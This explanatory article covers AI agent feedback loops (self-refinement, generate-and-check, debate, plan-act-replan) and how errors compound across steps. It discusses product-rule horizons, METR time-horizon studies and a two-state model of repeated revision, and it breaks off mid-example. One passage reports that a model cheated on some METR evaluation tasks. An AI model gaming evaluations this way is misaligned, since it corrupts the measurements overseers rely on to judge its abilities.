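# Debate, verification and self-refinement loops among AI agents, and how errors compound across their iterations

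## What an agent feedback loop is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that other software, called the harness, runs repeatedly with access to tools until it has finished a task. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any action the model can trigger through the harness, such as running a command, searching the web or editing a file. The model only writes text, so the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

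In a feedback loop, something examines or responds to an agent's output, and the result becomes input to the agent's next attempt. One pass through the loop is called an iteration, or a round when agents are debating. A second attempt can fix a mistake in the first or introduce a new one, and it always takes additional time and money.

### The parts of a loop

Every agent feedback loop has a producer, the model that writes the draft, the code or the next action. Feedback may come from the same model under a different prompt, another model, a test program or the outside world. The producer usually also performs the update, which turns the old attempt and the feedback into a new attempt. The loop also needs a memory of earlier passes and a stopping rule.

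An agent's memory is mostly text. A language model does not remember one call when it answers the next, so the harness has to put earlier drafts, results or notes back into the prompt. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) writes the agent's action at step t as aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ), where xₜ is the new input, Mₜ the memory, R the operation that reads from it, gₜ the current goals and π the model. It writes the next state of the memory as Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ), where U is the operation that writes to memory, oₜ is the environment's response and rₜ is a score, if there is one. The agent's actions therefore change the memory that shapes its later actions, so one wrong note can mislead it for many steps.

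A stopping rule ends the loop when a checker accepts the work, the agents agree, or the number of iterations reaches a limit. Most systems combine several such rules. The standard loop in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stops with success if a verifier passes the work, and calls in a human if the last three steps show no progress. It also has a default cap of 50 steps and a token budget. Tokens are the short pieces of text in which developers measure and pay for a model's work. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that without an effective limit of this kind, the loop can keep calling models and tools forever. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) adds that a loop should record why it stopped and should never count running out of budget as success.

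### One task, four loops

Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. It succeeds if the function passes three tests, returning 2 for [3, 1, 2], 7 for [7], and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2]. The last answer is 2.5 because the median of an even-length list is the average of its two middle values. The agent's first draft sorts the list and returns the item just past the halfway point, which works for odd-length lists but returns 3 for the four-item list.

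In self-refinement, one model produces, criticises and revises the work. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the model first receives the task alone and writes a draft. It then receives the task and the draft, with a request for feedback that points to a specific fault and proposes a concrete change. A third prompt contains the task, the draft and the feedback, and asks for a revision. On later passes, this third prompt includes all earlier drafts and critiques to discourage the model from repeating an error, while the feedback prompt contains only the task and the latest draft. The loop ends when the feedback contains a signal to stop or after a fixed number of passes, at most four in the paper's experiments. The loop never runs the function, so if the model overlooked lists of even length while writing the draft, it may overlook them again while reviewing it.

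A generate-and-check loop adds a verifier, which decides whether to accept an output. For the median function, the verifier can be the three tests. The harness runs them, and if one fails, the next prompt contains the task, the failed code and a report that [4, 1, 3, 2] gave 3 where the test expected 2.5. The loop ends when every test passes or the attempts run out. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a step between failure and retry. The model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts from the old code, the test results and that reflection. In the paper's programming experiments, the memory held one reflection at a time.

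The model in those experiments also wrote its own tests, up to six per function, which weakens the check. A model that gets medians wrong may write a test that expects 3. The faulty function then passes and the loop ends, which is a false acceptance. A correct function would fail the same test and go back for an unnecessary revision, which is a false rejection.

Debate replaces the verifier with other agents. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which three copies of a model first answer separately. The harness then shows each agent the other two answers and asks for an updated response. An agent's own earlier answer stays in its conversation, so it now has three versions of the median function to compare. The next round repeats the exchange with the updated versions. If two of the three versions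 mishandle lists of even length, the agents that wrote them may recognise the better solution and adopt it, or the third agent may adopt their approach instead. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found three common ways to settle on a single answer: a majority vote, a separate judge, and consensus, meaning that no agent objects. Almost all the systems in that review also capped the number of rounds.

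A plan-act-replan loop suits work that takes many actions. To add the median function to an existing program, for example, the agent might plan to find the right file, write the function, run the tests and update the code that calls it. After each action it receives the result and can change the rest of the plan. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists what the agent can do when a test fails: revise the code, inspect something the code depends on, try another tool, go back to an earlier state, ask for help or give up.

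OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in this way. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness appends each tool call and its output to the prompt, so on every pass the model has the instructions, the plan and the full record of its actions. When the record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool, so unless someone has added a separate check, the model's output alone determines when the loop stops.

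An agent's actions can also have lasting effects. An agent that deletes the wrong file on its second step cannot fix this by writing a better plan on its third. Most real work can't be reset between attempts, unlike the household simulations Shinn and colleagues used. In one of these, an agent that failed to examine a mug under a desk lamp wrote down what it should have done, and the harness reset the room before the next try.

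### Test results and opinions

The four loops differ most in where their feedback comes from. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as a test result, a proof checker's verdict or a tool's output. The report that the function returned 3 is external feedback. Model output stating that the function "handles all cases" is an opinion based on the same knowledge that produced the function.

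Researchers disagree about what counts as external feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also includes comments from humans and other models. For studying errors, it is better to separate other models' comments from checks such as running the code, whose result does not depend on any model's judgment. A second model can notice what the first one missed, but *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) observes that self-correction suffers when the source of the critique shares the producer's blind spots, and that debate among models with the same biases tends to end in redundant agreement.

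Macedo ranks checks on a ladder of five levels:

1. a deterministic check, such as whether a program's output matches the expected value
2. a fixed rule, such as a required format
3. a delayed result from the field, such as a customer's response
4. the judgement of a model
5. the approval of a human, which Macedo classes as supervision instead of automatic checking

The median tests belong to the first level if a person who understands medians wrote them. If the model wrote them, running the code is still a deterministic check, but the expected values are the model's unverified output. Many working systems use mixed checks like this.

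Even with perfect external feedback, the model must still use its own judgement, because a failed test shows that something is wrong but seldom shows what to change. Tayal and colleagues report that tool-based loops typically fail when the model receives an accurate error report but misidentifies the cause.

### What one pass can do

When an answer is simply right or wrong, one more pass has four possible outcomes.

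| | Correct after the pass | Wrong after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before the pass** | Correct work kept: the function still averages the two middle values | Correct work spoiled: a revision meant to simplify the code removes the averaging |
| **Wrong before the pass** | Wrong work repaired: the revision adds the averaging | Wrong work kept, or replaced by another error: the function now returns 2 for the four-item list instead of 3 |

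Huang and colleagues tallied their results slightly differently, putting all unchanged answers in one category. Splitting that category matters for the arithmetic because an unchanged answer may be right or wrong. The retention rate is the chance that a correct answer stays correct after one more pass, and the repair rate is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. Together they determine the accuracy at which a long loop settles.

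Larger pieces of work, such as reports and websites, are harder to sort into the table because the same pass can make them better in one respect and worse in another. Madaan and colleagues noticed such mixed results when their models revised acronyms.

### Loops and chains

In a chain, each step builds on the output of the one before, and the process never returns to an earlier step. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of writing marketing copy and then translating it. If the copy states the wrong price, a faithful translation will too. A chain's result is right only if every step is, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A loop returns to the same piece of work, so a later pass can correct an earlier one, but it can also spoil a good result.

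Most real systems combine chains and loops, because large tasks need dividing into stages and each stage needs checking. In 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a typical case, a system of three agents that builds whole applications. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the application one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would. The system is a chain from the specification to the first feature, and from each feature to the next. Within each feature it is a loop, because work that falls below any of the evaluator's thresholds goes back to the generator with detailed comments. When asked for a game-making program, the planner specified 16 features in ten stages.

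The inner loop can keep an error from spreading down the chain only if the evaluator can detect it. A mistake in the specification is harder to catch because the evaluator's criteria come from that same specification. The engineer kept the planner away from technical detail out of a related concern that early errors would cascade into everything built on them.

Loops also contain chains. A single pass of self-refinement has two steps, feedback and revision, and any error in the feedback carries over into the revision. Memory carries errors from one pass to the next in the same way.

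### Majority vote

The usual baseline for judging a loop is majority voting, which takes several attempts at a question and chooses the most common answer. It involves no feedback because no attempt influences another. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) applied it to language models by running one model many times on the same question, with some randomness so that its reasoning varied, and counting only the final answers. If five attempts give 18, 26, 18, 14 and 18, the answer is 18.

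The comparison is needed because loops use the model several times. Three agents that each answer once and then go through two rounds of debate produce nine responses. Beating a single response is therefore a weak test, and Huang and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with a vote among nine independent responses. If the debate cannot beat that vote, its gain may come entirely from the number of attempts rather than the discussion.

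Wang and colleagues note that voting needs answers from a fixed set, or at least a way to tell when two answers agree. Two correct median functions may not share a line of code, so voting on them would require running every candidate on the same inputs and counting matching outputs. Voting also selects a wrong answer if most attempts make the same mistake.

### Origins and present use

Engineers built feedback into machines long before language models existed. Macedo traces the agent loop to the sense-plan-act cycle of robotics and to a scheme in which self-managing computer systems monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The language-model versions arrived in 2023, with *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* in March and Du and colleagues' debate method in May. In October, Huang and colleagues questioned how much of the reported improvement came from self-correction, and the argument has continued since.

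By 2026 loops of this kind were common in commercial coding agents, and developers had begun to put further loops around them. An outer loop decides when to start the agent, checks its output and starts it again. In *Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) describes the practice as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent", and quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, as saying that he no longer writes prompts for the model himself. Macedo examined fifty such loops from a public catalogue, which is not a random sample. Half relied mainly on a deterministic check and eleven on a model's judgement. A single agent did all the work in 39 of the fifty, and a person had to start the loop by hand in 39.

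## Why failure probabilities multiply in a chain of steps

Suppose each of the agent's four steps for adding the median function to an existing program has a 95% chance of succeeding, and failed steps are never corrected. The chance that all four succeed is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. For ten equally reliable steps it is about 0.60, and for fifty it is under 0.08.

Many doubts about long-running agents rest on this arithmetic. The multiplication is correct, but assuming the same failure probability for every step is a strong assumption. Real agents fail more often at some steps and less often at others.

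### The product rule

Let p₁ be the probability that the first step is right, p₂ the probability that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. The probability that all n steps are right is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the steps influence one another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* to calculate a guaranteed minimum reliability for reasoning that builds on its own earlier results, without assuming that the steps are independent.

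If the probability has the same value p at every step, the product becomes pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success level s and taking logarithms gives n ln(p) = ln(s). The number of steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to s, known as its horizon, is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At s = 0.5, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives a horizon of 69 steps, and an accuracy of 0.999 gives 693. Horizons in the table are rounded to the nearest step.

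| Chance that a step is right | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 4 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon (the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude from this that raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Scores on short tasks can therefore level off while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially.

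By the same arithmetic, requiring higher reliability greatly shortens the tasks an agent can be trusted with. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error, but if the required chance of success is 99%, the task can be at most ten steps long.

### When the assumptions fail

Anyone who raises an average step accuracy to the power n assumes that accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one.

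When accuracy varies between steps, a forecast based on the average accuracy overestimates the chance of completing the task. If nine steps always succeed and a tenth succeeds half the time, the average accuracy is 0.95, but the chance of completing all ten is 0.50, not the 0.60 given by multiplying 0.95 by itself ten times. A forecast based only on the early steps will also be too high for an agent that gets worse as it goes on, and too low for one that improves with practice.

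Variation between tasks has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent never gets a step wrong in half of its tasks and gets each step right nine times in ten in the other half. The average success rate per step is again 0.95. If every task has fifty steps, the agent completes just over half of them, nearly all from the easy half. Calculating from the average alone would give 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

Dependence between errors can raise or lower the chance that every step is right. Suppose each of ten steps is right 95% of the time. If the errors always occur together, perhaps because the agent misread the request, all ten steps are right in 95% of runs. If no run contains more than one error, the ten 5% risks add up and only 50% of runs are error-free. Independent errors give 60%, close to the bottom of that range, so errors with a common cause usually make pⁿ too pessimistic.

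An agent is also more likely to succeed if it can notice and repair its mistakes. In that case, pⁿ is the chance of making no mistakes at all, which may be far below the chance of finishing with correct work. Checks with retries are one way to recover, but Liu and colleagues show that extra retries make a step less likely to run out of attempts and do not fix wrong work that passes the check.

### LeCun's argument against generating text token by token

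In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the product rule to single tokens in a talk at New York University, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates one token at a time, each based on all the tokens before it. If every token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and no later token can bring it back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

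One can accept the formula but dispute LeCun's pessimism, because the formula sets no lower limit on e. His conclusion also depends on the claim that e cannot keep falling. Sinha and colleagues, who make similar assumptions in their own derivation, point out that small reductions in e allow large increases in length.

Tokens are also a poor unit for counting risks. Many only complete a word or phrase that earlier tokens have already determined, and many others have several acceptable alternatives. A 1,000-token answer may contain only a few dozen places where a wrong choice would spoil it.

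The assumption that errors are never corrected has held up worst. A model can write a wrong line and replace it two lines later. In the arithmetic tests of Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably manage more than six additions when it had to answer at once, while DeepSeek-R1, a version that writes out its reasoning first, managed over 100. R1 produces far more tokens per answer, which would have made it less accurate if the error rate e were fixed and errors could not be corrected.

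LeCun's formula still describes fairly well systems that cannot detect their own errors and have no outside check. Adding a check can greatly increase the number of steps a system can complete. MAKER, a 2025 system that splits a task into tiny steps and takes a vote on each, completed more than a million steps.

### A running sum and a record full of mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a long task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge to measure how accuracy changes over many steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and reports the running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning.

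All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having every total right fell below 50% within 15 turns, which means its chance of getting the next turn right averaged less than about 95.5%. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the chance of having every total right would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models kept their totals correct for many more turns than smaller ones, although nearly all of them had the knowledge to do a single step.

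Accuracy on individual turns also fell. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy could have fallen because the prompt grew longer or because it now contained mistakes.

To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones and chose what share of them would be wrong. When the invented answers were all correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. In three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B), the effect of length had almost vanished, but self-conditioning had not. Self-conditioning probably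 occurs because language models learn to predict how a text is most likely to continue, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

Self-conditioning does not affect the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only once the record contains an error. Each factor in the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ is the accuracy of a step when all earlier steps were correct. Self-conditioning makes the agent less likely to succeed after its first error, so it matters most in loops, whose purpose is to repair errors.

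Earlier errors had little effect on thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were equally accurate whether all or none of the earlier answers in the history were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. First, these models were trained partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of plausible continuations of the text. Second, the experiment removed the models' reasoning from previous turns, and their reasoning on each new turn did not refer back to old answers.

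Removing old turns from the prompt also helped models without thinking mode, though this works only if the task doesn't depend on the removed material. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped less. Gemma3 models improved at first and then ran out of room in the prompt, while the Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

It is harder to say how common self-conditioning is in real work. The researchers read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that something like it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. The annotations can't show whether an agent that repeats a mistake is imitating its own record or doesn't know what else to try.

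In the last test, models received many words in a single turn and had to report only the final sum. Among 2025 models, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5 was equally accurate at every step and never corrected itself, its result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

A newer experiment suggests that a single figure for step accuracy can hide differences between tasks and changes over time. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, a ledger of 400 records and scored each part of its answers separately. The model had to number each record, add two integers and recognise any record it had seen before. Its numbering was perfect over 8,000 steps, and its additions failed on roughly 0.4% of steps throughout. Errors in recognising repeats rose from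 0.19% of steps in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. Part of that rise reflects harder questions, because only the second half could contain repeats from 300 records earlier, but the model also began to report new records as repeats.

The numbering had been perfect, but it failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. When Serval changed one past number in the model's history by ten, the model counted on from the wrong value in all 20 runs and never corrected it. An outside reminder of the true count, repeated before each record, fixed the problem within two steps. The mechanism differs from self-conditioning because the model kept adding one correctly while the old error stayed in the total.

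### Ord's half-life model

Nobody can say how many steps a real software task contains, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler et al., 2025), a study from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by the time a human expert needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon need not work for two hours. The study used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

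Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a form of the product rule explains these results. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, with the 50% horizon T₅₀ as its half-life:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and the length for 99% success should be about a seventieth.

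This curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, or about a quarter as long. The curve predicts a third, and the difference is within the noise. The curve also explained why the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at the same pace, since a falling failure rate lengthens both by the same factor.

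A constant failure rate fitted the human results poorly. People in METR's study succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, but it was still above 20% at twelve hours. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% for twelve hours, an arithmetic slip that understates the gap.) People might be better than AI agents at recovering from mistakes. As Ord noted, the pattern could also come from pooling people of different ability, for the same reason that mixing easy and hard tasks made pⁿ too pessimistic.

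In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate for AI agents too. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the exponent t/T₅₀ becomes (t/T₅₀)^k. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

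| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The half-life model was therefore too pessimistic about long tasks and too optimistic about short ones. The difference is large at high reliability: for an agent with a two-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is a little under two minutes under a constant failure rate, but about six seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain.

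A falling failure rate may reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks rather than an agent that grows more dependable as it works. METR's data record whether an agent completed tasks of various lengths, not when it went wrong, so either explanation could produce the same curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides good evidence for a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If every task were a coin flip, all six results would agree on only about 3% of tasks, instead of two-thirds.

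*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the data about as well as a chain of steps does, without assuming one. It treats each attempt as a contest between agent and task, much as chess ratings predict the result of a game, and uses the time humans take as a measure of the task's difficulty. If this model is right, long tasks are hard because they tend to contain harder problems, and an agent that fails them may need more ability rather than fewer slips.

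The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. This is far from what a constant failure rate per minute would predict, which is that a 30-minute task is as hard to complete as ten three-minute tasks in a row. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

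### The latest horizons

By early 2026 the horizons had grown well beyond those in Ord's first essay. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If each model's failure rate per human minute were constant, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be about one-twelfth of the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes. However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

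The shortage of long tasks soon became the main obstacle. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June, METR also could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

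METR responded in November 2026 with new measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

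The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's time horizons may not fully carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may arise because Naam extrapolated the estimates from a general index of benchmark scores. Some of it probably comes from the work itself, since METR's tasks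 are self-contained and most have clear criteria that a program can check, while company research is messier.

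## A two-state model of repeated revision

The product rule treats every error as final, but a loop can correct wrong answers as well as introduce new errors into right ones. The simplest model of a loop puts each answer in one of two states, right or wrong, and assumes that the retention rate, k, and the repair rate, r, are the same on every pass. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced these two measures for language models under the names confidence level and critique score.

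### How accuracy changes from pass to pass

Let A(t) be the share of answers that are right after t passes, so that A(0) is the accuracy of the first drafts. Before pass t, a share A(t−1) of the answers is right, and a fraction k of these stay right. The other 1 − A(t−1) are wrong, and a fraction r of these become right. Adding the two groups gives

A(t) = kA(t−1) + r(1 − A(t−1))

Suppose k is 0.95 and r is 0.20. If 60 of 100 first drafts are right, one pass on average keeps 57 of them right and repairs 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 65%. A second pass raises it to 68.75%. But if 90 of the 100 first drafts are right, the same pass turns 4.5 right answers wrong and repairs only 2, so accuracy falls to 87.5%.

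Accuracy stops changing when repairs and losses balance. If U is the accuracy at which this happens, then r(1 − U) = (1 − k)U, which gives

U = r / (1 − k + r)

In the example, U is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Subtracting U from both sides of the recurrence gives A(t) − U = (k − r)(A(t−1) − U). Each pass therefore multiplies the distance from U by k − r, and after t passes

A(t) = U − (k − r)ᵗ(U − A(0))

Here k − r is 0.75, so every pass removes a quarter of the remaining distance. A loop that starts at 60% reaches 75.3% after five passes and 78.9% after ten, while one that starts at 90% drops to 82.4% after five. (If r were larger than k, accuracy would jump from one side of U to the other on each pass.)

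Individual answers keep changing after average accuracy has settled. At 80% accuracy, each pass in the example still makes four correct answers wrong and four wrong answers right out of every hundred.

### The break-even condition

Another pass raises accuracy only while accuracy is below U. The same condition can be written in terms of the two rates:

r / (1 − k) > A / (1 − A)

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, offer this inequality as a test of whether to iterate. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derived it independently and points out that the requirement rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the repair rate must be more than three times the rate at which the loop spoils right answers, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times that rate. A loop that starts at 95% and spoils more than one right answer in 19 will therefore lose accuracy even if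 it repairs every wrong one.

Measured rates show the same effect. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to revise their answers once without new information. The tests included school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and yes/no questions about short passages (BoolQ). The last column of the table applies the formula for U to four of the results.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Long-run accuracy at constant rates |
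|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 86.1% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 87.6% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose 25 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. The larger one changed only about one in 18 of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell. Across the whole study, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

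Some of these changes may have little to do with reasoning. Scoring programs usually mark an answer wrong if they cannot read it, so a revision can gain points by putting the same answer in a readable form. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) ran the same models on the same tasks with two sets of prompts, one of which often caused answers to be cut off. Revision appeared to lower scores with one set and raise them with the other, and formatting accounted for nearly all of the difference. The smaller Llama model started at 17% on school arithmetic, which is low enough that formatting may explain part of its gain.

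Accuracy before and after a revision also does not determine k and r. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 arithmetic problems correctly before revising and 183 after. Reitich notes that the revision may have repaired none of the nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17. If those rates persisted, long-run accuracy would be zero in the first case and 92% in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of whether each answer was right before and after the revision.

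### Predicting five rounds from one

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the formula for A(t) and tested whether one round of revision is enough to predict the next four. They used eight models, among them GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets covering arithmetic, programming, instruction-following and general knowledge. After each answer they asked the question again, showing the model only its latest answer. They estimated k and r from a single round and plotted the predicted curve against the measured accuracy for five rounds. The curves were close, though the comparison was by eye.

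They call U an upper bound because accuracy in their main experiments started below it and rose towards it without passing it. U is a lower bound for a loop that starts above it, as two of their experiments show. When they artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B to values between 0% and 100%, every run converged on the same figure, so the runs that started above it lost accuracy. When they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, the model began to abandon correct answers on GSM8K. This lowered U below the accuracy of the first drafts, and accuracy fell towards it with each round.

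Under the formula, a loop with fixed rates cannot raise accuracy above U, but a better model or prompt changes the rates and so moves U. The formula therefore does not support Yang and colleagues' broader claim that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning revision without outside feedback. If a perfect checker preserves every right answer, k is 1 and U is 100%, as long as a wrong answer to any question has some chance of being corrected.

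The evidence is also narrower than eight models and eight datasets suggest. Because of the cost, the researchers ran only some of the 64 combinations, and they show all eight models only on BoolQ, where each yes/no question has one wrong answer. On such a question, if a language model sees only the question and its last answer, its chances of keeping or changing that answer can't depend on the round, so the two-state model is true by construction. The experiment then tests only whether the average over many questions behaves the same way. The researchers checked directly that k and r stay constant for one language model, Llama3-8B.

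All eight models are now old, and except in the "Are you sure?" case, they were simply asked again. Many loops in practical use also show the model its earlier drafts and critiques, so its chances of correcting a wrong answer or abandoning a right one may differ between the first pass and the fourth. In debate, those chances also depend on the other agents' answers. A competing mathematical model treats debate as a martingale, a process whose expected value stays the same from round to round.

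### Easy and hard questions

Even if k and r are constant for each question, they may not be constant for a set of questions. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and the initial answers are right for 60 of the easy questions and 40 of the hard ones. On each pass, the loop keeps every right answer to the easy questions and repairs half of the wrong ones, but on the hard questions it repairs nothing and makes a tenth of the right answers wrong.

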